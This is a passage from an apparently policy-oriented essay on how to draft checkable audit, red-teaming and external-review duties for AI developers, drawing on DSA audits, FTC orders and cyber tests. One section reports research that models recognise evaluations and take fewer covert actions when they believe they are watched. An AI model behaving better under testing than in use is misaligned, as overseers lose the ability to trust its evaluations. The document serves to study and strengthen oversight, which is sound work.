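| Adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Companies failed most often on Article 16(5), which requires a message with specific contents, and almost never on the broadest duties. No auditor found that a platform had enforced its rules without diligence, objectivity or proportion, though users who have disputed moderation decisions may doubt that.

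The withheld conclusions do not explain the difference. Even if every auditor who declined to conclude on Article 34(1) had reached a negative conclusion, the share of negatives would have risen to only 23%, about half the rate for Article 16(5).

Several other explanations are plausible. A large platform sends huge numbers of notices, so it has many chances to miss one, but it writes only one main risk assessment a year. A notice that omits the options for redress also plainly lacks something the law requires, while even a poor risk assessment still counts as a risk assessment. Companies may also have assigned more senior staff to systemic risk, which was the subject of most of the Commission's formal requests for information.

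Precise wording does not by itself produce failures either, since every company passed the specific duty to provide a contact point. Article 16(5) also contains a vague phrase, "without undue delay", and its share of negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% in one year although the law had not changed. Whether a duty leaves a record of each act that an auditor can check may matter more than how precisely it is worded.

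The way auditors approached systemic risk supports this explanation. Albert reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedures: whether the company had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard, and had paperwork that matched the law's formal requirements. For example, companies must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, who came from three different firms, recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when to do this. They did not name a feature that should have triggered an assessment. Naming one would have required them to decide what "critical" meant.

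The Commission's regulation goes further and requires auditors to analyze whether the company identified risks appropriately and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing the risks before and after the company introduced the safeguards. These instructions explain evaluative terms with other evaluative terms. An auditor who wants to judge substance can cite them, as FTI could, but one who prefers to check paperwork can also claim to have followed most of the steps.

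KPMG reports that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds and presents this as steady improvement. Companies probably did improve, since many had built their compliance systems only recently. But X's negative findings on systemic risk also disappeared from the totals when BDO declined to judge those duties, so the share of negatives can fall without a company fixing anything.

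### Why a company's own definition can pass

The first DSA auditors worked under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past financial statements, and so did BDO. The standard does not let an auditor use just any yardstick. It requires "suitable criteria", which must have five characteristics. Two of X's definitions show how the test works:

| Characteristic | What it requires | "Rapidly" means 24 hours to review a case | "Proportionate" means following X's policies |
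|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps its intended readers make decisions | Yes | Partly |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could affect those decisions | Doubtful, because a review is not yet a reply | No, because the policies could be excessive |
| Reliability | Different auditors would measure the same thing consistently | Yes | Only if the policies are clear |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias | Arguable | Doubtful |
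| Understandability | Readers can tell what the criteria mean | Yes | Yes |

The judgments in the last two columns are open to argument, but none of the five characteristics depends on who wrote the criterion. ISAE 3000 allows the party under audit, among others, to design criteria for a single engagement, provided that the auditor finds them suitable and readers can access them. Either the company or an outsider could therefore write a definition that is neutral or biased. The standard also presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, which may help explain why EY felt able to copy the DSA's text even where it was vague.

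This makes the auditor's assessment of suitability an important safeguard. BDO acknowledges in its report that different acceptable benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements". A reader would therefore want to know why BDO considered X's benchmarks acceptable, but it gives no reasons for accepting the definitions above.

The standard's methods of gathering evidence can increase the auditor's dependence on the company. Solarova and colleagues list these methods as inspecting records, observing a process, questioning people, obtaining confirmation from third parties and repeating a procedure. Accountants developed them for fairly stable systems such as ledgers, and several start from material that the company supplies. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed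 to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be checking the company's claims against other claims by the same company. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also create simulated users and observe what the system shows them.

A financial auditing experiment that Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson published in *The Accounting Review* in 1996 suggests why auditors may not push back against a convenient definition. They gave experienced auditors a case in which the client wanted to use an aggressive accounting method, one that made its finances look better, and the relevant standard was vague enough to leave room for judgment. They varied the engagement risk, the danger that working for the client would later harm the auditor, for example through a lawsuit.

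Auditors tended to allow the client's preferred method when the risk was moderate and to require a more conservative one when it was high. In both cases, they tended to interpret the same standard in a way that supported their decision. The vague wording allowed either interpretation, so their incentives could influence the result.

The experiment used a hypothetical accounting case and did not show that auditors act in bad faith, since they may have sincerely believed their interpretations. But the findings fit the DSA reports fairly well. An auditor who accepts Meta's 72 hours avoids an argument with a paying client and runs little risk, because no authority has set a shorter limit. Once the Commission opens an investigation, the risk of being publicly wrong increases, and many auditors decline to reach a conclusion.

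A drafter of an AI safety obligation can reduce this freedom by stating who settles the meaning of an undefined term:

> The auditor shall define each term that this framework leaves undefined. If the auditor adopts the developer's definition, the auditor shall publish the definition and the reasons for finding it suitable.

This clause would rule out EY's arrangement with Meta and give outsiders a written basis for criticism, though it would not remove the commercial pressure on the auditor. Illinois could adopt a similar rule before its first audits of AI developers in 2028.

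### "Reasonable" security in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has tried both vague and more specific obligations. For years it settled cases over poor data security with orders requiring companies to maintain a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. An outside assessor had to report on the program, usually every two years for twenty years.

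The orders left much of the meaning of their terms to the company and its assessor. In a 2018 paper for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the lawyer Megan Gray criticized assessments under FTC orders for relying on statements by the company's own management. In the best-known example, under a similar order on privacy, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users without their informed consent. PwC's finding may have been correct for the controls it examined, but it gave the FTC little evidence of whether those controls were enough.

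*LabMD v. FTC*, decided by a federal appeals court in June 2018, showed the legal weakness of such orders. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with the personal information of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonably designed security program.

The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, but still threw out the order as unenforceable. It imagined a later hearing at which the FTC accuses LabMD of violating the order because its program lacks some security measure. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable program needs the measure, and LabMD's expert disagrees. The order does not mention the measure, so the judge cannot tell from its text which expert is right. The court reasoned that a judge who sided with the FTC would in effect be adding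 a new requirement to the order and punishing LabMD for having violated it.

Two auditors who disagree about "adequate red-teaming" are in much the same position as those experts. However, the ruling does not make every vague duty unenforceable. It concerned an order against a single company, and a court could enforce that order with heavy penalties. The ruling also binds federal courts in only three states. Legislatures still write "reasonable" into statutes, and courts interpret what it means.

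The FTC changed its orders in 2019. Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, described the changes in a January 2020 post and cited the LabMD ruling as one reason for them:

| Matter | Earlier orders | Orders from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the program | "Reasonably designed" safeguards, with few details | Specific measures, such as staff training, access controls, monitoring, software updates and encryption |
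| Assessor's evidence | Could rest heavily on management's statements | The assessor must identify the evidence behind each conclusion, such as samples, interviews and documents |
| FTC's control over the assessor | Limited | The FTC can approve the assessor and withhold approval later |
| Company leadership | Little direct involvement | The board receives the program in writing, and a senior officer certifies compliance every year |

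Under the new orders, an assessor can find that a required measure is missing without first deciding whether a reasonable program would include it. The orders still leave some terms unquantified, and a company has to judge how much training or monitoring suits its risks.

Facebook's experience is some evidence that the change affected what assessors report. Its new privacy order, which took effect in 2020, barred the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions. In May 2023 the FTC said that the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program, and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta disputed the FTC's case. The contrast with PwC's favorable report is encouraging, but it involves one company, and the new order changed the assessor's duties and the company's program at the same time. The contrast also isn't proof that users' data became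 safer, because a more thorough assessor would find more problems even if security had not changed.

### Guidelines and standards from outside the company

A public authority can also define a vague term. The DSA requires platforms open to children to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect them, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what this involves. Some reports from the 2026 audit round are still to come, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Meta, for instance, described the provisions as "fully integrated".

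Auditors still have to check a company's claim that it follows the guidelines, and companies decide how to describe their own measures. But auditors now have a common reference that no single client wrote. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push users toward less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant. The guidelines probably made that finding easier to defend, but FTI had reached the same result the previous year, when the guidelines were new, so its willingness to disagree with its client also mattered.

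The EU's AI Act leaves much of the work of defining its vague terms to standards bodies. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or education, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their makers to reduce the remaining risks to a level the makers judge acceptable. The act does not set these levels. The European Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonized standards. Once the Commission has published the reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

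The arrangement has advantages over the DSA audits. Companies learn the standard before the audit, and every company can use the same one. The drafting rules of CEN and CENELEC are also based on the ISO/IEC Directives, which ban quality words. Industry still has considerable influence because companies send many of the experts on the committees, but these companies have to persuade competitors and other participants, while Meta only had to inform EY.

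Standards also take time to write. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft standard written for the act, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. A standard may also describe how to choose a threshold without setting one. The company would then again set the threshold itself, and the auditor would check the procedure it used.

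Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice until a harmonized standard covers their duties. Under the Code, each developer sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. An outside evaluator can question those criteria, but for now the developer is the first to define "acceptable", much as Meta was with "timely".

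## Red-teaming: what a testing duty has to specify

A duty to red-team has to specify the conditions of the test. Two teams could test the same model in the same week and reach opposite results because one had more time, better access or an easier target. No single number can therefore define "adequate red-teaming" in the way that Meta could define "timely" as 72 hours.

### How little the current clauses require

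Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, includes red-teaming among the company's protections against jailbreaks. It does not specify how much red-teaming is required, what qualifications the testers need or what counts as a pass. Anthropic could arguably comply by having one employee try a few known jailbreaks every month. The policy is more specific about classifier guards, the automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, which must be at least as robust as the first version Anthropic used. An auditor could check this by testing the current guards against the first version, if Anthropic kept a working copy.

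Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. A company could also reach such a target by cutting its bounty rewards until skilled outsiders stopped taking part. The target appears in a table summarizing commitments from elsewhere and probably comes from Anthropic's safety roadmap, whose goals the company describes as "not hard commitments".

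In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to showing that its safeguards are "sufficient". As part of the evidence for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's safety overview cites a program of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". An auditor could confirm that the program exists, but "rigorous" is OpenAI's own judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI for never discussing what level of assurance would suffice.

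European law is slightly firmer. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A one-day session with a written summary would count as adversarial testing, but a regulator could argue that its methods were not state of the art. The Code of Practice also calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, but lists red-teaming only as one example of a suitable method.

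A drafter cannot yet borrow the missing details from an international standard. ISO/IEC has been preparing a standard on red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, since April 2025, and the German standards body's catalogue lists it as planned. The stated scope of Part 7 is guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming, so a company that ignored it might not breach anything. A more general part of the series, published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), does contain requirements. Under it, tests are chosen according to a system's risks, so the amount of testing would probably still depend on how the company judges those risks.

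Anthropic says it stays general because it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. That is a fair reason not to name a particular test years ahead, but a company can still promise to write down the conditions of each test before it begins.

### What the UK's hardest cyber test depended on

A result published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much these conditions matter. Its researchers built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

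*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. AISI warns in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on.

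The safeguards were only one of the conditions behind the score:

| What a testing duty must fix | AISI's test |
|---|---|
| Harm tested for | Unaided takeover of a well-secured company network |
| Model version | For GPT-6.2 Astra, a pre-release version |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Testers' skill and access | The models worked alone, with more initial access than AISI intended |
| Time and money | A median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
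| Definition of a success | Obtaining one specified administrator credential |
| Stopping rule | 12 runs for each Astra model, one of them unfinished |
| Consequence of a failure | None set by the test |
| Record | A public technical report with a long list of caveats |

A testing duty should name both the harm and the task that stands in for it. A test that is too easy can hide the difference between two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 100% of the time on short network attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. Irregular also reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The testers evidently had different targets in mind, and OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the same undefined word,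 "hardened".

A testing duty has to specify which version of a model is tested, because developers often keep training a model after testers have seen it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier AISI network in six of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier version. Chance could explain that gap, since two equally capable versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had solved, so a report on the old version would probably have understated the danger.

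A testing duty has to specify **whether safeguards are on or off**. Testing with them off measures what a model can do, while testing with them on measures how hard it is to make the model do it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure does not contradict AISI's. If the duty doesn't specify the setting, the developer can publish whichever result looks better.

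**Skill and access.** Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a setup error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into its outer machines. The published success rate does not show how the models would have done without this help. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off some built-in protections that did not work in the simulation. However, AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

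A testing duty has to specify the time and money allowed for testing. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have turned at least six of its 11 successes into failures. Its score would have fallen below 50%, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

**The definition of a success.** Checking whether a model obtained a particular credential requires no judgment. But Zorz lists among AISI's caveats that this goal is narrow, since an intruder would usually want to use the access. Biological risks are harder to score because two specialists may disagree about whether an answer would help a novice. Testers need a scoring guide before they see any answers.

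**The stopping rule.** GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The success rate is 100% if that run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. The choice hardly matters here, but a developer that could discard "interrupted" attempts after seeing them could remove unfavorable results. It could also stop testing before any run failed.

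A testing duty has to specify the consequence of a finding. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model, and AISI's finding supported that rating but didn't block anything. A developer's own duty has to do more than support a rating, or the developer could find a serious danger and release the model anyway.

**The record.** Because AISI published its caveats, readers can see that "12 out of 12" does not describe attacks on a company whose security staff are actively defending it. The nine-page report in the March example might leave out any of these caveats.

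### What a clean result proves

Developers usually hope to report that no attack succeeded. How much this proves depends first on the number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

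Any higher success rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because a model that gives way 5% of the time would produce that record in about one of every five tests. One success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound on the attack success rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 470 attempts in total, with no further successes, to bring it back to 1%.

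These figures assume that the developer ran the test once. If the true success rate is 1%, about 5% of 300-attempt batches will contain no successes by chance, so a developer that ran 14 batches would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one such batch to publish.

The attempts also have to resemble those that real attackers will make. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, in which 72 attack scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successes. A researcher's later targeted attack worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample. Treating all 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate. Treating the ten runs of each scenario as a single attempt gives a more cautious bound of about 4%, still far below 60%. These bounds cover only further attempts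 of the kind already made, and the researcher made a different kind. Attackers try new methods all the time, and once one of them publishes a method that works, everybody who copies it may succeed.

A different problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave better there than in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Although that score does not show that recognition changes behavior, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it does. OpenAI models took fewer covert actions when they believed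 they were being evaluated.

Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting tests. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can control sabotage by its models, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

If a model recognizes half of its tests and always behaves well when it does, only 150 of 300 clean attempts provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, so the upper bound doubles to 2%. If it recognizes every test, the attempts provide no evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a related worry, that a model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. An action taken once in 100,000 opportunities would have about a 0.3% chance of occurring in 300 attempts.

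A model's recognition that it is being tested weakens a result like AISI's much less, because a model can hide an ability but could hardly have obtained the credential 12 times without being able to. Drafters should therefore treat a success as strong evidence of danger and a clean result as weaker evidence of safety.

### Duties of effort and duties of result

A testing duty can specify the work, such as ten days of attacks by each of two specialists (a duty of effort), or the outcome, such as an attack success rate below 1% (a duty of result), but companies can game either kind.

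A developer could satisfy a duty of effort with little useful testing by hiring specialists who know biology but have never attacked a model, withholding access until the eighth day, or assigning them to test its strongest safeguards. A fixed number of hours also becomes outdated when AI systems do the testing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's, so a 40-hour minimum would require very different amounts of testing from the two models.

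A duty of result instead tempts developers to choose easy attacks. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 requests and the model fails to refuse 85 of them, or 8.5%. Adding 7,500 crude requests that any model would refuse lowers the failure rate to 1% without making the model safer. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with its 91.5% figure, and the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is informative if both models faced the same requests. But outsiders cannot interpret the percentage without knowing what the requests were.

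Developers can also train a model to resist the attacks in the test. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which is a sensible way to catch old faults that return. A low success rate for those attacks would be weak evidence that the model resists new ones.

Duties of result also penalize a company for hiring good testers, since the company is in breach if they find ways around its safeguards and compliant if they find none. Companies may also hesitate to promise an outcome that partly depends on other people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a duty of result in form, though "acceptable" left the required result undefined. In the current version, Anthropic expects to meet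 its own criteria for protection against chemical and biological misuse, but does not guarantee it because attackers keep adapting. It attributes the wider change in its policy to competition, arguing that a developer that paused alone could leave AI development to less careful ones.

The most workable duty probably requires a minimum amount of skilled testing and sets a fixed consequence for any successful attack. That consequence should be a delay and a repair rather than a finding of breach, so that the company has less reason to prefer weak testers.

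### Reporting standards

An auditor who did not attend the tests depends on what the testers wrote down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist for how AI developers report chemical and biological evaluations in the documents they publish with new models. Its three lead authors independently extended an earlier checklist, using shortcomings they had seen in recent reports and their own views on which details help readers interpret the evidence. They then refined it with comments from specialists in evaluation design, misuse risks and transparency.

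A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing otherwise. Graders can disagree about when to give the half point, as they can with Stelling and colleagues' scale. But the STREAM team tried the scoring on several existing reports to check that the wording was clear and consistent.

The follow-up study *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate STREAM, so any gaps would not mean the developers had ignored it. One aim of the study was to find out which recommendations developers would struggle to follow.

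A drafter could address the record problem by requiring developers to satisfy each criterion in a dated edition of STREAM. The date matters because the STREAM team expects to revise the standard as evaluation methods improve. The drafter would have to adapt the criteria for cyberattacks or loss of control. Some details about biological risks may be too dangerous to publish, but the duty could require the developer to give them to the auditor in confidence.

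However, good reporting does not improve a poor test. A developer that made 30 careless attempts could earn full marks under STREAM by describing them all perfectly. The report would still serve STREAM's purpose, because a reader could see how little the developer had tried.

### Rewriting the red-teaming half of the clause

The example clause required "adequate red-teaming" before deployment. A version that an auditor could check might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

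> Before the developer deploys a model, the head of model testing must arrange red-teaming for each severe risk named in the developer's policy. The testers must attack the exact version that the developer will deploy, once with its safeguards on and once with them off. For each risk, two specialists with at least five years' experience in that field and one year's experience of attacking AI models must each work for ten days. They must have full access from the first day and at least $10,000 for model usage. Before testing begins, the specialists must write a plan that defines a success and sets the number of attempts, with at least 300 against the active safeguards. They must choose the attacks themselves. The testers must complete the whole plan and repeat any attempt that a technical fault interrupts. If an attempt succeeds against the active safeguards, the developer must not deploy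 the model until it has fixed the flaw and the specialists have made 300 new attempts without a success. The developer must keep a time-stamped log of every attempt in every round for five years, and must give the auditor the plan, the log and the results.

The clause applies to every model, so the developer cannot avoid testing by deciding that a model poses no significant risk. Red-team successes with the safeguards off do not delay the release, but they show which dangers only the safeguards prevent, and therefore where a fault in the safeguards would matter most.

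Rule 3 lets the specialists learn from each attempt and change their approach. Their attempts are then no longer independent, so the developer could not properly claim that 300 attempts without a success put the success rate below 1%. The rule is still worth having, because real attackers learn too, and a varied search by skilled people is more likely to find a serious weakness than 300 runs of a fixed list. A developer that runs several rounds may get a clean one by luck, so Rule 6 ensures that the auditor sees how many rounds it took.

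The main objection is that this testing takes too much work. If the policy names four severe risks, each release requires 80 days of specialists' work, compared with the roughly 50 days that five employees spent on the model in February. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would struggle to keep up. The drafter could let minor updates rely on earlier tests, but would then have to define "minor", preferably by what the developer changed rather than by how risky the developer thinks the change is.

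## External review: who reviews, what they see and what they may say

The two specialists in the rewritten clause report to the developer, which probably wants the release to go ahead. The other half of the example clause, "with external review where appropriate", should bring in somebody with less at stake, but its wording barely requires that. A developer could comply by paying a former employee to read a summary of the tests a month after the release, under a contract that forbids her from publishing anything.

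To exclude that kind of review, a drafter has to settle six things:

- who chooses and pays the reviewer
- what the reviewer may see
- whether the reviewer judges compliance, adequacy or both
- when the review happens
- who controls what the reviewer publishes
- what the developer has to do after a bad finding

### Terms at four companies

Safety frameworks tend to let the company decide whether a review happens at all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation of a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic makes its case about how dangerous its models are in documents called Risk Reports. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised outside review of these reports only in certain circumstances.

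In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would report incidents, help assess how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations to work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

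Google took part in an earlier exercise, in which METR examined four companies under the same procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The table compares these arrangements. For OpenAI, it uses the agreement with Transluce because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. A dash marks a point that the published terms described here leave open.

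| | Anthropic (METR's embedded team) | OpenAI (Transluce's pilot) | Google DeepMind (METR's early 2026 exercise) | G42 (its framework) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and pay | Anthropic chose METR; evaluators should hold no equity in it | OpenAI approves each staff member; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Google agreed to take part | G42 commissions the reviewer |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information | — |
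| Question | Both compliance and adequacy, in Amodei's pledge | Adequacy of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Adequacy | Compliance, with separate advice on tests and safeguards |
| Timing | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | February to March 2026, designed to be repeated | Advice "as deemed appropriate" |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Company approves the release of non-public information | — |
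| After a bad finding | — | Full report goes to a board safety committee | Company receives a private report | — |

The last row is the weakest because nothing in the published terms requires OpenAI to delay a release or fix a fault in response to what Transluce finds. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

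"Employee-like" also needs a definition, because a payroll clerk and a researcher who trains models are both employees but see very different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access too, but in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the pilots fell far short of it. Transluce says the same of its own agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that the pilots are useful and that OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but considers Altman's promise unmet. If Altman had promised "the same access as a member of the alignment team", an auditor could check whether he had kept the promise by comparing two lists of permissions.

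Transluce's agreement with OpenAI handles refusals well because Transluce will publish which requests for access it made, which ones OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will know what Transluce asked to see and could not, even if OpenAI refuses everything.

Some outside work is hardly review. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Such work may well reduce risk more than a critical report would. But a developer should not be able to fulfil a promise of "external review" by hiring outside help for its engineers.

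### How to satisfy the EU Code without a review

The EU's Code of Practice is firmer. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code defines "adequately qualified", while most quality words in safety frameworks are left undefined. Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk in question, experience of evaluating models and appropriate information security, and have agreed to protect confidential business information.

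The Code exempts a company from external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a comparison based on benchmark scores and known differences between the two models. The second is when the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

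Suppose a developer wants to avoid a review. It publishes a call for evaluators in late July, when many people are away, and closes it 20 business days later. It requires applicants to have the security arrangements of a defense contractor, which a nonprofit with 30 employees is unlikely to have. It also defines confidential information so broadly that an evaluator could publish almost nothing. Two organizations apply. One fails the security check, and the other refuses to sign the confidentiality terms. The developer has searched and failed to appoint anybody, so it releases the model based only on its own tests.

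The European Commission's AI Office could object that the search was a sham, and signatories to the Code are expected to act in good faith. But the Office would have to show that the developer's standard for "appropriate" security was unreasonable, and high security is easy to defend for a model that could help somebody build a weapon. The exemption also has a legitimate use, since few organizations can do this work.

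The other exemption also has a gap. A model that was already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as the reference even if no outsider has evaluated it. A new model could then skip external evaluation because it is similar to an older model that was never externally evaluated.

A drafter could keep both exemptions and make them harder to abuse. The drafter could require the developer to send the AI Office the text of its call for applications, the name of every applicant and the reason for each rejection. The security requirements could be the ones the developer already sets for contractors with the same access. A reference model could count only if an independent evaluator had tested it.

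### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows what a reviewer can report when it has access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument about misalignment, including claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment the company has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it existed. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not external because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

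Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the published evidence.

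An auditor who can record only a pass or a fail would struggle with METR's opinion, which is a pass if the duty is to keep the risk low but close to a fail if the duty is to show that the risk is low. A company could truthfully announce that METR had agreed with its conclusion, and most readers would take that as an endorsement of its safeguards. METR's main reason for agreeing is also likely to stop applying, because the next model will be more capable.

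In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence of this, partly because the sample was small and the response options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such work in key fields.

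Anthropic was then expected to revise the report. METR published one review of the original and another that anticipated the changes, and advised readers to use the review of the original. Drafters should copy this practice, because if a company rewrites its document after seeing the criticism and the public sees only a review of the new version, the public can't tell how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider corrected it.

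A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with a trigger, Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models, as they stood in mid-July, was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Redaction, delay and veto

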